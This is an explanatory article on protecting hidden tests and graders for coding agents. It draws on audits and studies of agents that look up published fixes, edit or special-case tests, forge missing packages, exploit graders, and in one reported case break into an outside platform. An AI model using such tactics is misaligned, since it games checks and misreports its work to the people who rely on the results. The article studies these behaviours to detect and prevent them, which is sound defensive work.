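A container cannot remove what a model learned in training, so the test cases have to change. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), a benchmark of long chains of engineering requests, grades agents with public, official test suites. To catch memorised answers, it also uses altered versions of the tests, such as tests for the Ethereum blockchain with different account balances.

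### What audits found when separation failed

In late 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an audit of its own agent evaluations on the website of NIST, the US standards agency. A language model searched the logs for cheating, and people checked each case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

One benchmark, Cybench, consists of 40 hacking challenges in which the agent must find a secret string. The audit found three cases in which GPT-5 used a solution published online to solve a challenge, and one in which o3 did. CAISI also discovered that it had left a solution string in a configuration file, where agents found it.

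Of 498 bug-fix tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o3 solved two by reading a newer version of the project. Claude Opus 4 also looked at later versions, but CAISI found no case in which it saw the actual fix. Attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. Several models edited the test files, for example, but gained nothing because the scoring system restored those files before grading. CAISI warns that its search may have missed cases, so these counts are minimums for the runs it examined.

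The coding-tool company Cursor reports far higher numbers for a later model. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain had an auditing agent read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The auditor concluded that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. The agent found the fix on the public web in 57% of all runs and in the project's history in 9%.

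Cursor then removed the history and restricted internet access.

| Benchmark and model | Open access | Restricted access | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro, Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, GPT-5.5 | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

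The 63% overstates how much Opus 4.8 depended on the leak. Runs that retrieved the fix account for about 55 of its 87.1 points (0.63 × 87.1), but the score fell by only 14.1. So the model could apparently solve roughly three quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer, although it may have remembered some fixes from training. Dan and colleagues saw something similar when a model copied published solutions word for word on 351 tasks. With the code-hosting site GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them, about two thirds.

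Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It sells coding agents and its own model, Composer, and it recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as its own CursorBench. However, Composer had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, a result that doesn't favor Cursor. Jain gives no error rate for the auditing agent, but the changes in score don't depend on that agent's judgment, so they are the stronger evidence.

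The rate of lookups varies a lot between setups. Dan and colleagues found that only 32 of 642 runs by Claude Opus 5, a newer model, contacted a code-hosting site when the network was open. They had also repaired the tasks and removed the fixes from the project history, and either change could have affected the rate. Jain notes that instructions make a difference too, since telling a model to keep working without stopping led to more attempts to cheat.

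Cursor's restricted setup still allowed access to package registries, which Jain calls a best-effort control. CAISI had seen o3 use a package manager to install a newer version of the project it was fixing, so a registry can contain the answer. A team can avoid this by installing the packages an agent needs before it starts work.

These benchmarks use bugs that somebody has already fixed in public. Nobody has published the solution to the shop owner's new checkout, so the internet is probably a smaller danger to the owner than a test file left on the agent's machine. But agents can also break through a boundary. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026), OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026, apparently mainly to understand how the scorer worked.

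### A guarded folder, a separate store and a separate grader

AgentOps, a toolkit for people who work with coding agents, keeps hidden scenarios in a folder called `.agents/holdout/`. A notice in the folder forbids the agent writing the code from reading the scenarios. The toolkit also installs a hook, a small program that runs when the agent attempts an action and can block it. The documentation page, *scenario*, describes the folder as outside the codebase, but the agent can reach it. The page's list of common problems includes an agent that read the hidden scenarios because nobody had installed the hook.

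Under a sensible AgentOps rule, the agent that writes the code must not write its own scenarios, and a model that writes them should work in a separate session without seeing how the code works. This helps prevent the code and the scenarios from sharing the same misunderstanding, wherever the team stores the scenarios.

StrongDM often stores its scenarios outside the codebase. How much this protects them depends on what the agent's login can open. If the shop owner moves the refund test to a second repository but lets the agent work under the owner's account, the agent can still open the test. McCarthy doesn't say who holds the credentials for StrongDM's scenarios.

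Cuadron and Gupta separate the agent from the hidden tests most strictly. Their agent works offline in one container, with every package already installed, and the tests run in another. Even if the agent learned a password for the tests, it would have no network connection to use it over.

| Design | What keeps the agent out | Who holds the credentials |
|---|---|---|
| AgentOps | A written rule and a hook | Nobody separately: the agent's own access is enough if the hook is missing |
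| StrongDM | Storage that is often outside the codebase | Not stated |
| BOBA-Bench | A separate container and no network | The people who run the grader |

In BOBA-Bench, the work goes from completion claim to verdict as follows:

1. The agent decides that its code meets the specification, commits the code to the project's history and submits it.
2. The grader, in its own container, receives that history and nothing else from the agent's container.
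3. The grader runs the hidden tests for this request and for every earlier one.
4. It records any silent miss or regression.
5. The agent hears nothing about the verdict and receives the next specification.

A shop owner could copy most of this with a second account on a rented server, at some extra cost. The agent's account could submit finished code but could not log in to the server or read its files.

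### Rules, read-only tests and hidden tests

A rule against cheating works much better on some tasks than on others. For *ImpossibleBench* (October 2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini altered tests in two existing coding benchmarks so that the tests contradicted the written task. If the task asks for a function that recognises prime numbers, for example, the altered test might require the function to classify 7 as not prime. An agent that follows the task must fail, so any pass counts as cheating. They tested eight models: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder.

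GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks on real software projects when one expected value in the tests was altered, and in 2.9% of short contest problems altered the same way. In both cases, the agent could read and edit the tests but was told not to change them, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

Zhong and colleagues also compared strict and loose instructions on tasks with two contradictory tests. On contest problems, the strictest wording reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%. On software projects, strict wording reduced it only from 66% to 54%, and reduced Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. This suggests that a written notice may not be enough to keep agents out of a holdout folder.

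Restricting access to the tests made a bigger difference. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests on software projects, cheating fell to nearly zero, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks and stopped agents from editing the tests. This helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. Agents could still write special code for the test cases they read.

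The near-zero figure shows that hiding tests removes the opportunity to cheat rather than the inclination, since an agent that can't see a wrong expected answer has little chance of matching it. According to a footnote in the conference submission of *ImpossibleBench*, most of the few remaining passes seemed to come from code written to accept a wide range of possible tests.

Letting agents report a faulty task also reduced cheating. When Zhong and colleagues told agents to submit a particular phrase if the task had an error, GPT-5's cheating on software projects with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. The instruction had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Newer models have replaced all of these models, so the rates are out of date, but a team can easily add both hidden tests and a way to report a problem.

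### Why the validator must not trust what the agent left behind

The hidden tests are most exposed during grading, because that is when the agent's code runs close to the expected answers. An early version of one grader in the benchmark by Zeng and colleagues let the submitted program read those answers. A program written to exploit this passed 62 of 133 cases without doing the work. The fixed grader runs submitted code under an account with few permissions, and only the administrator's account can open the expected answers.

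Zeng and colleagues found the weakness by attacking their own graders. They treat every submission as possibly hostile and take several precautions:

- They rebuild the program from its source code and ignore any finished version in the agent's workspace.
- They shut down anything the agent left running before they calculate the score, and they keep the score where the agent's code can't change it.
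- They give no credit if the build fails, grading runs out of time or a group of tests runs fewer cases than it should, so a submission can't pass by preventing tests from running.
- For speed tests, they create new inputs during grading and check correctness and speed on different inputs. Otherwise, a program could store its answers the first time and look them up the second.

Changes left behind in the agent's container can also make a grader reject honest work. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, the grader ran in the container that the agent had just used. Dan and colleagues found 44 runs in which the grader couldn't install its hidden tests because the agent had edited a file that the tests also needed to change. In the example they describe, the agent had to edit that file to solve the task correctly, but the grader rejected the solution. The repaired grader restores such files first, and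 none of those failures recurred.

The same grader could also give full marks to an agent that did none of the work. Dan and colleagues showed this with a test agent that left the source code alone but tampered with a program the grader relied on. They now save the agent's changes as a patch (a file that lists the edits to the project), apply it to an untouched copy of the project, and run the tests there.

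### Would a clean rebuild expose a fake package?

Suppose the checkout needs a package from a payment company and the agent can't download it. The agent could report the problem, or it could write a stand-in with the same name that approves every payment. With the stand-in, the shop's tests pass but no money arrives.

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, November 2026), a student report from Uppsala University, tested what agents do in this position. The agents had to set up a project so that its tests would run, but the tests needed a package that the agents had no legitimate way to get. Any agent that passed had therefore invented a replacement or changed the tests.

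With a simple agent built for the study, both Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna faked the package in all 16 of their runs. Adding a tool for reporting problems made no difference by itself, because neither model used it. When Matter combined the tool with an explicit ban on replacements and ended the run as soon as the agent reported a problem, neither model faked the package in any of its 16 runs.

Banning agents from faking the package was less reliable on its own. In SetupX, an existing tool for setting up projects, Qwen3.5-Plus faked the package in 15 of 24 runs with the ban in its instructions, compared with all 16 runs without it. Some agents quoted the ban and then gave reasons for faking the package anyway. One described its fake package as "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround."

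The rates apply only to a few impossible tasks and two main models, so they don't show how often agents fake packages in everyday work. But the grading does show that fakes can survive a rebuild. After each run with the simple agent, Matter copied the final state of the agent's container into a fresh container with no network and ran the tests there. The fakes still passed because the copy included them.

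Whether a fake survives therefore depends on what the validator copies.

| What the validator starts from | Does the fake survive? |
|---|---|
| A copy of the agent's finished container, as in Matter's grading | Yes |
| A replay of the agent's setup commands, as in Repo2Run, another setup tool | Probably, if one of the commands created it |
| The agent's patch on an untouched copy of the project, as in SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Only if the fake is in the patch |

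Dan and colleagues caught real examples with the patch method. In three tasks, when Gemini couldn't download a package, it forged the package or faked the records for it. Claude Opus 5 and another model, Inkling, also forged packages. All of these submissions passed in the agent's container but failed in the clean one, because the forged files were not part of the patch.

A fake that the agent commits with the rest of its code would still get through. Dan and colleagues therefore inspect patches for signs such as a large new folder that imitates another company's software. The shop owner can more simply install the payment package directly from the payment company and run one hidden purchase through its test service. If the company's records show no payment, the checkout is fake even if it passes the other tests.

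### How to notice a leak

The agent's logs are the obvious place to check whether it reached the criteria. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes a run whose log shows the agent downloading the exact test file it was supposed to write. The paper also warns that an undeserved pass isn't always cheating. In one case, the agent claimed that an article confirmed its answer, although it had retrieved only the article's introduction.

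Reading logs takes time, and models that do it can miss much of the cheating. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 look for cheating in runs that the researchers knew were dishonest. The models caught 86–89% of it on contest problems but only 42–65% on software projects. In one case, Claude Opus 4 accepted an agent's claim that it had kept an outdated setting for compatibility, although the task was to stop relying on that setting.

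Planting a decoy gives clearer evidence of cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds hidden solutions and tests to 89 command-line tasks and records whether agents exploit them. This method detects only the use of planted shortcuts, so an agent that cheats in another way counts as honest. A shop owner who tries this should clearly mark the decoy as off limits, or an honest agent may mistake it for a requirement.

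New cases can detect a test that the model memorised in training, which logs and decoys cannot. Suppose checkouts from the same agent pass 95% of the old refund scenarios but only 70% of new ones that are equally hard. Either the old scenarios have leaked, or the agent has learned too much about them from earlier verdicts. In both cases the owner should replace them. AgentOps encourages this by flagging any active scenario older than 90 days.

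Another approach is to include tests that nobody can pass reliably without seeing the answers. *Do Coding Agents Deceive Us?* (2026) proposes CapCode, a method for building sets of coding tasks with randomised tests that cap even the best honest solver's expected score below full marks. A score well above that cap is evidence of cheating. In experiments on several datasets, the method detected cheating without changing how the models ranked. The paper also proposes CapReward, a training method that discourages models from trying to score above the cap, and reports that it reduced cheating.

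A simplified version shows why this works. Suppose the owner writes 20 tests about details that the request leaves open, such as whether a receipt number starts with A or B, and tosses a coin to choose each expected answer. An agent that hasn't seen the answers should get about ten right. The chance that it gets 18 or more is

$$\frac{190 + 20 + 1}{2^{20}} \approx 0.0002$$

where 190, 20 and 1 are the numbers of ways to get exactly 18, 19 and 20 right. A score that high almost certainly means that the answers have leaked.

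The owner must leave these 20 coin-toss tests out when judging the work, because the request doesn't imply their answers. A normal score on them doesn't prove that the holdout stayed hidden, since an agent that opened the file and copied only the $88 refund would still get about ten right.

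## What the agent learns from a failed validation

Even if a holdout never leaks, it loses some of its secrecy each time the owner reports a result. Suppose the checkout fails the refund scenario and the owner wants the agent to fix it. The owner could send any of these messages:

- "Verification failed."
- "The test `refund_after_coupon` failed."
- "The test `refund_after_coupon` expected $88 and got $110."

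After the first message, the agent has to search the whole checkout, and the three visible tests don't help because they all pass. After the second, it knows where to look. The third includes the answer, so the agent could pass the test by returning $88 for any discounted jacket. More detail makes a repair more likely, but it also brings the holdout closer to a visible check.

### Repairs after a bare "verification failed"

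Cuadron and Gupta tested the shortest message on their chains of 20 requests. They usually withheld the verdict, but in this test they told the agent when external verification had failed and gave it one repair round before the next request. The message didn't name a test or describe the fault.

With this message, all ten models completed more chains. The gain ranged from 1 percentage point for GPT-5.6 (45.7% to 46.8%) to 22 for GLM-5.3 (46.4% to 68.6%), although the 95% interval includes zero for three of the ten. The repairs also raised, by 3 to 9 points, the share of chains in which a working test broke at some point, probably because each repair took place in a new conversation and the agent had to work out how its old code worked before changing it.

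In an earlier version of the experiment, with five models, the agent stayed in the conversation where it had made the mistake. Chain completion rose by 8 to 16 points under a stricter rule, which required every request to pass after at most one repair.

The paper gives several repair rates, which differ because they count different things.

| Setting | What the rate counts | No message | One bare message |
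|---|---|---|---|
| Same conversation, five models | Failed requests that then passed | Not measured | 29–45% |
| New conversation, ten models | Newly failing tests that passed after the next request | 8–30% | 28–60% |
| New conversation, two models | Occasions with a failing test that one round put right | Not measured | 13–17% |

The last rate is low partly because a stubborn fault counts again after each later request.

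The repairs seem to fix the actual faults. In the same-conversation version, agents failed the next request 3–12% of the time after a successful repair and 23–31% of the time after an unsuccessful one. The next request has its own hidden tests, which the agent had been told nothing about, so a repair that merely satisfied the old tests would not have helped much. Agents may have repaired the easier faults, which would exaggerate the difference. But across all cases, repaired or not, the message still cut failures on the next request by 6 to 11 percentage points.

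As a control, Cuadron and Gupta gave three models the same faulty code in a new conversation, without the message, and had them move on to the next request. The restart didn't help. Claude Fable 5 failed about 4 points more often than when it continued in the old conversation, and the other two models changed by about a point or less. They conclude that the message makes the difference, not the fresh start. However, these agents never went back to the old request, so some of the message's effect could come from the extra time spent on that request. Asking an agent to recheck its previous work, without saying that it was wrong, would separate the effect of the extra time from the effect of being told about the error.

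### What naming the failed tests adds

Some agents got the names of the failing tests with the message, while others got only the message, repeated after each failed repair. The table shows the share of misses repaired for the four models with complete results.

| Feedback | GPT-5.6, same conversation | Kimi K3, same conversation | Claude Opus 5.5, new conversation | GPT-6.1, new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
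| Bare message, one round | 30.0% | 31.1% | 16.8% | 12.6% |
| Bare message, up to four rounds | 47.6% | 52.6% | 28.8% | 14.4% |
| Bare message, up to eight rounds | 53.9% | 58.7% | Not run | Not run |
| Named tests, one round | 46.4% | 46.8% | 44.5% | 37.1% |

In the same conversation, naming the failed tests once helped about as much as three rounds of saying only that something was wrong. Repeating that bare message helped less each time, and no round after the fourth added more than about 2 points. In a new conversation, four bare rounds helped much less than one round that named the tests. An agent with no memory of its earlier work has little to work with if it gets only the bare message.

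Naming the tests also made the agents more likely to break tests that had been passing. For both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1, this happened in about 12% of the rounds that named the tests, compared with 7% and 5%, respectively, of the rounds that didn't. Cuadron and Gupta attribute this to the agents changing more code when they know what to fix.

A more serious limitation is that each repair was judged by the same tests the message had named. In the shop, an agent told about `refund_after_coupon` might carry the discount into the order record or add a special case for jackets, and either would count as a repair. For the bare message, the next request provides an independent check, but the paper reports no such check for repairs made after the tests were named. We therefore know that names help agents pass the named tests, but not how much of the improvement extends to other cases.

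### How a reused holdout wears out

Brief feedback can reveal a lot if the agent gets it often enough. Suppose the owner's holdout consisted of the 20 coin-toss tests described earlier, whose answers the request doesn't determine. An agent that sees its score after each attempt can change one guess at a time, keep the changes that raise the score, and have all 20 right within 21 submissions without learning anything about checkouts. If the owner says only whether all 20 passed, the same agent needs about half a million attempts on average.

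Statisticians call this problem adaptive data analysis, in which the analyst chooses each new test of the data after seeing the results of earlier ones. It is hard to correct for, as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. Someone who knows in advance which versions they will test can correct for the number of versions, but an agent that reads each verdict before writing the next version can't list them in advance.

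Their solution is to put a program, such as Thresholdout, between the analyst and the holdout. Thresholdout compares the result on the analyst's own data with the result on the holdout. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ, the analyst gets the holdout result with random noise added. A shop owner could adapt this by telling the agent only whether its hidden pass rate was close to its visible one.

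*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a simpler rule for machine-learning competitions in which teams repeatedly submit predictions to climb a public ranking. The organiser reports a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Suppose the margin is 5 points and a team's best score is 80%. If its next version scores 83%, the organiser reports 80% again. If the version after that scores 86%, the organiser rounds the result and reports 85%. The margin stops a team from learning from tiny changes in the score. In the coin-toss example, a margin of 10 points would hide the effect of changing a single guess.

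Under the usual competition rules, the worst possible error in the public score grows with the square root of the number of submissions. With the Ladder, it grows far more slowly, with the cube root of the logarithm of that number. Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to real submissions from a contest on the competition site Kaggle. The resulting ranking differed little from Kaggle's own, so the restriction did little harm to honest teams.

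The Ladder's worst-case error also shrinks only slowly as the holdout grows. Halving it takes about eight times as many test cases, or about six times with the randomised version in Hardt's *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017). *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that a participant with several accounts weakens the protection, so the organiser needs more cases in proportion to the number of accounts. A team that runs ten agents against one holdout and lets them share what they learn has the same problem.

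### How many verdicts a holdout can survive

A short calculation shows how quickly verdicts can use up a holdout. Suppose the hidden tests are $n$ independent cases drawn at random from everything customers might do. For a version of the code written without any knowledge of those cases, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the hidden pass rate overstates the true one by more than $\varepsilon$. It is at most

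$$e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Now suppose the agent has received $k$ verdicts, each a single "yes" or "no". There are at most $2^k$ possible sequences of answers. Apart from random choices that have nothing to do with the tests, the agent's final code depends on the tests only through that sequence, so it must be one of at most $2^k$ versions. The chance that at least one of them gets a misleading score is no more than the sum of their separate chances:

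$$P(\text{hidden rate} - \text{true rate} > \varepsilon) \le 2^k e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

This is the argument from description length that Dwork and colleagues use, applied to pass rates.

SpecBench has 93 hidden tests per task on average. With $n = 93$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the limit is about 0.0006 if the agent has had no earlier verdict, and it doubles with each verdict the agent receives.

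| Earlier verdicts | Limit if work can continue after either answer | Limit if work stops at the first pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.006 |

The last column applies to a common special case, in which the run ends as soon as the work passes. Every earlier verdict must then have been "failed", so ten verdicts allow only 11 possible final versions instead of 1,024, and each further verdict adds one more instead of doubling the number. The doubling matters when the agent learns from both answers, for instance whether each new version improved on the last, or when the same hidden tests judge a long series of changes.

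A full list of results reveals far more. With 93 tests there are $2^{93}$ possible lists, so the limit is far above 1 after a single round and guarantees nothing. Adding tests doesn't help, because each new test also lengthens the list. If the owner names only the first failing test, there are 93 possible messages, and the limit after one round is about 0.05. A descriptive name such as `refund_after_coupon` reveals more, because the agent can also infer what the test does.

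The same formula gives the price of a verdict. To keep the limit where it was, the owner has to add

$$\frac{\ln 2}{2\varepsilon^2} \approx 9$$

independent tests for each extra yes-or-no answer, again with $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

Real test suites don't meet the assumptions. Owners choose their scenarios deliberately, and one broken function can fail 20 tests at once, so 93 tests may count as far fewer than 93 independent cases. That makes the limits in the table too low. But the calculation also assumes the worst case, in which the agent uses every verdict to work out the tests' answers. An agent that responds to "failed" by rereading the request and fixing a real fault makes the code better, and its later pass reflects that improvement. The numbers are most useful for comparing kinds of feedback, and they don't give the actual probability that a checkout is broken.

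### How much agents overfit in practice

In ordinary machine-learning work, agents seem to overfit far less than the worst case allows. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents train models on eight datasets, including images, text and census records. The agents repeatedly submitted models for scoring on data they couldn't see. In one condition they received the full score each time, and in the other they received only one bit, indicating whether the new model beat the best so far.

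The agents did as well with one bit of feedback as with full scores, or slightly better, on all eight datasets. The researchers also tested the models on data that played no part in the search and found little overfitting under either kind of feedback. In the one-bit runs on the five classification tasks, results on this data were within 2 percentage points of results on the data used in the search.

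Bertran and colleagues think this is because good solutions are simple to describe. An agent chooses a type of model, a training method and a few settings, and these choices carry over to new data. To test the idea, they had a second agent rebuild each model from a description of at most 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), without access to the scoring data. The rebuilt models matched the originals at 38 of 41 points in the searches.

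The researchers then tried to cause overfitting by giving agents the scoring data and telling them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 points in these searches, the score was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data, often because the agent had trained on the scoring examples. A second agent working from a 128-token description couldn't reproduce any of those 38 advantages.

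These results are only partly reassuring for the shop owner. The scoring sets held thousands of examples, too many to fit in a short description, but an agent that learns about a single scenario can easily memorise the answer, because "refund $88 on a discounted jacket" fits in one line. The one-bit result still suggests that withholding detail doesn't always slow an agent down. It clearly did in the repair experiment, perhaps because finding one specific fault in a large project is a different kind of search from choosing a better model.

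*Chasing the Public Score* tested agents that could read the correct labels. Under pressure from users, they often made gains on the public score that didn't carry over to a private evaluation. More capable agents tended to exploit the score more often (a rank correlation of 0.77). Neither study covers a coding agent that receives repeated verdicts from a small hidden test suite.

### A controller that refuses to stop

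A harness can also use the verdict to keep the agent working. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested controllers, programs that sit between the agent and its task, on jobs with a target number. In one job, the agent had to search a software project for 10, 25, 50 or 100 items that matched a description, such as certain tests or documents. A hidden verifier counted the distinct valid items. One controller blocked the agent from finishing until it reached the target.

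This prevented false completion claims from ending a run, but agents still submitted the same items repeatedly, and their success rate dropped sharply as the target grew. In a second job, made up of small data checks and repairs, agents completed none of the tasks with either this controller or an ordinary one.

Tracking progress helped. For the first job, Cai and colleagues built another controller that recorded which items the agent had submitted and which pages of search results it had seen. It removed duplicates and moved the agent on to new pages. With this controller, agents succeeded in 69–78% of the tasks. With an ordinary controller, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 31% in one agent framework and 17% in another. On the data job, agents succeeded in 25–50% of the tasks with a similar controller that tracked unfinished items. These controllers did some of the work themselves, so the results can't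 be attributed to better information alone.

In these jobs the agent learns which items counted and how many remain, which is much more than a pass or fail. That does no harm when the items are the whole task, since an agent that finds 100 valid items has done what the user asked. But a refund scenario is only a sample of what the shop needs, so it could no longer serve as a holdout once the agent had received such feedback on it. The owner could instead have the controller track the written requirements, which the agent may see anyway. The controller could refuse a completion claim until the agent has dealt with coupons, tax and refunds, and leave the hidden scenarios until afterwards.

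### Choosing what to tell the agent

The owner has four main options.

| Policy | What the agent hears | What the final pass is worth |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict only | Nothing while it can still change the work | Full value, because no earlier verdict influenced the code |
| A few bare verdicts | "Failed", up to a limit set beforehand | Slightly less with each round |
| Named failures, then retired | Which tests failed | Little, unless the owner adds new cases |
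| A second holdout | Anything from the first holdout and nothing from the second | Full value the first time the owner uses the second holdout |

A single verdict is enough for an owner who only has to accept or reject the work, but it gives the agent no chance to fix a fault that might take only a few minutes. Verdicts without details suit a small holdout that the owner can't easily replace, though the repair results suggest stopping after about four verdicts.

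Naming the failed tests gives the agent the most useful information. Once the owner has named a test, it should move to the visible suite, where the agent can use it to check that later changes don't break the repair. But the tests that stay hidden are then the ones the code already passed. If the code fails 20 of 93 hidden tests and the owner moves those 20, passing the other 73 again shows only that the repair didn't break them. The owner needs new tests to find out whether the code now works more generally.

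A second holdout provides those cases. Kaggle does something similar, using one part of its hidden data for the public ranking during a contest and another for the final ranking. The difficulty for a small project is having enough scenarios to divide. Suppose a checkout mishandles 20% of the cases customers bring, and the scenarios are independent. It would pass all 20 scenarios about 1% of the time, but if the owner uses 14 for feedback and saves six, it has about a 26% chance of passing those six:

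$$0.8^{6} \approx 0.26$$

An owner with 20 scenarios might therefore do better to save ten for the final check, which reduces that chance to about 11%. The other ten are still enough to give the agent several useful failures. The saved scenarios should cover the same kinds of interaction in different forms, such as a coupon that has expired by the time of the refund. If the work fails the final check and the owner tells the agent why, the owner has to write new scenarios before the next final decision.

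## What fresh validation costs and when it pays

Once the owner reveals a hidden scenario, somebody has to write a new one, which can easily cost more than running the tests. Cuadron and Gupta give figures for most of the costs in BOBA-Bench, their benchmark of 20-request chains.

| Cost | What it pays for | Figure from BOBA-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and maintaining criteria | Hidden tests, and updates when the requirements change | For the median request, 31 new lines of tests, compared with 50 new lines elsewhere |
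| Clean environments | A container that can build and test the project from scratch | 225 of 397 worked on the first try |
| Validator computation | Running the tests | About $0.001 per check |
| Delay | Waiting for the verdict | 16–17 seconds for the median check |
| Repair rounds | Further attempts by the agent | 47–294 extra model calls per chain |
| Human triage | Someone to decide whether the work or the test is wrong | No figure |

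### Running the tests is the cheap part

The $0.001 is an estimate for a rented machine with four processors, at five cents per processor per hour. It excludes starting the machine, idle time, writing the tests and human review. By a similar estimate, the agents' work cost $9 to $22 per chain on average, depending on the model, or about $0.45 to $1.10 per request. Running a hidden check therefore adds well under 1% to the agent's bill. Using a language model to judge scenarios would cost more, because it has to read a record of each run.

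Cuadron and Gupta also didn't have to write their tests, because the projects' developers already had. The shop owner has to work out every expected refund, and some of those answers will go out of date. Over 20 requests, the developers' later changes made 24.5% of the tests for earlier requests obsolete. If the shop starts charging $5 for returns, the correct refund on the discounted jacket falls from $88 to $83, and the old test rejects correct work until somebody updates it.

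Setting up environments also takes work. Of the 397 environments, 172 failed at first, and GPT-5.6 got 167 of those to pass by editing their build instructions. An audit of the repaired environments then found tricks such as code that changed test results, and the researchers discarded 32 environments. An owner who lets an agent build the validator's environment should have someone else check it.

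A 17-second delay hardly matters, because the agent can wait for the verdict before it starts the next task. But checks can take much longer. Cuadron and Gupta dropped two chains because verification took over 30 minutes. If a person has to check the result, the verdict may not come until the next day. The agent then either waits or builds on work that may be wrong.

These benchmark figures don't show how long validation delays releases in a working team. StrongDM uses hidden scenarios in its everyday work, but neither McCarthy nor Willison says what a validated change costs there or how long validation delays it.

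### StrongDM's spending and its simulated services

McCarthy gives a practitioner's rule of thumb that a team has room for improvement if it hasn't spent at least $1,000 on tokens per engineer that day. That sum covers everything the agents do, including writing the code, so we can't work out from it what the scenarios cost.

Willison objects that this method could add $20,000 a month per engineer to costs. He finds it far less interesting at that price, because the main question becomes whether the products earn enough to cover it. A $200-a-month subscription is enough for his own experiments, though he isn't running many testers around the clock.

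StrongDM also had to build copies of six outside services its software depends on: Okta, Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. Heavy testing on the real services would run into usage limits and charges, and might look like abuse. McCarthy says the copies let the team run thousands of scenarios per hour and try out failures that would be dangerous on a live service.

As Willison understood it, the team gave its agents a service's public documentation and had them write a copy of the service that responds to the same commands. Jay Taylor, who created the copies, aimed for full compatibility with the popular software libraries that customers use to connect to the real service. Those libraries give the team a check that its agents didn't write, although it covers only what the libraries do. Somebody also has to update a copy when the real service changes.

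Neither account gives the cost of building the copies. McCarthy says only that such copies had never been economically feasible before. The shop owner doesn't need a copy as long as the payment company offers a test service.

### What repairs add to the bill

Each repair round in BOBA-Bench took 12 to 98 model calls on average, depending on the model. Repairs raised the median number of calls per chain by anywhere from 17 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 163 for GLM-5.3-Flash. These increases are smaller than the 47 to 294 in the table, probably because a few chains used most of the extra calls. They amount to 8% to 35% of the same model's median without repairs.

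Repairs also raised the share of chains with a regression by 3 to 9 percentage points, so the validator has to rerun the old tests after every repair. This is affordable when a check costs a tenth of a cent, but much less so when a person has to try each feature by hand.

### How often hidden tests are wrong

A false rejection can take as much effort to handle as a correct one, since somebody has to investigate it and the agent may use a repair round on work that was already right. Two OpenAI audits found many faulty tests in widely used benchmarks.

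SWE-bench Verified contains 500 bug-fix tasks with hidden tests. Three software engineers reviewed each task before the benchmark's release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each of these tasks, and another team rechecked any fault they found. At least 59.4% of the 138 had a serious fault in the tests or the task description.

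- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow, meaning that they required a particular implementation. One task asked for a diagram tool to read type hints, which are labels for the kind of data a program uses. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task never mentioned, so a working solution with any other function name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide, meaning that they checked behaviour outside the request. In one project the developers had fixed three bugs in a single change. The task described one of them, but the tests covered all three.
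- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed. The faulty tasks it found make up about 16% of the full 500, and the 362 tasks it didn't choose may include more.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Agents reviewed these, with a researcher making the final judgment, and found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In a separate review, five engineers looked at each suspicious task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew the recommendation it had made five months earlier to replace SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro.

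This 30% includes tasks that were broken because their tests were too weak and let incomplete work through, so it is not a false-rejection rate either. The engineers chose weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

Both benchmarks took their tests from real changes to existing projects. Developers had written those tests to check one particular solution and had often settled the details in discussion. An owner who writes the request and the tests together should do better, but can still forget to write down a rule that seems obvious, such as how to round the tax on three stickers.

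### Why an unfair hidden test is hard to notice

If a test requires the name `get_annotation` but the request never mentioned it, an agent that can read the test can tell the owner about the omission or simply use the name. If the test is hidden, the agent learns only that its work failed, and the owner can't tell this failure from any other until someone compares the test with the request.

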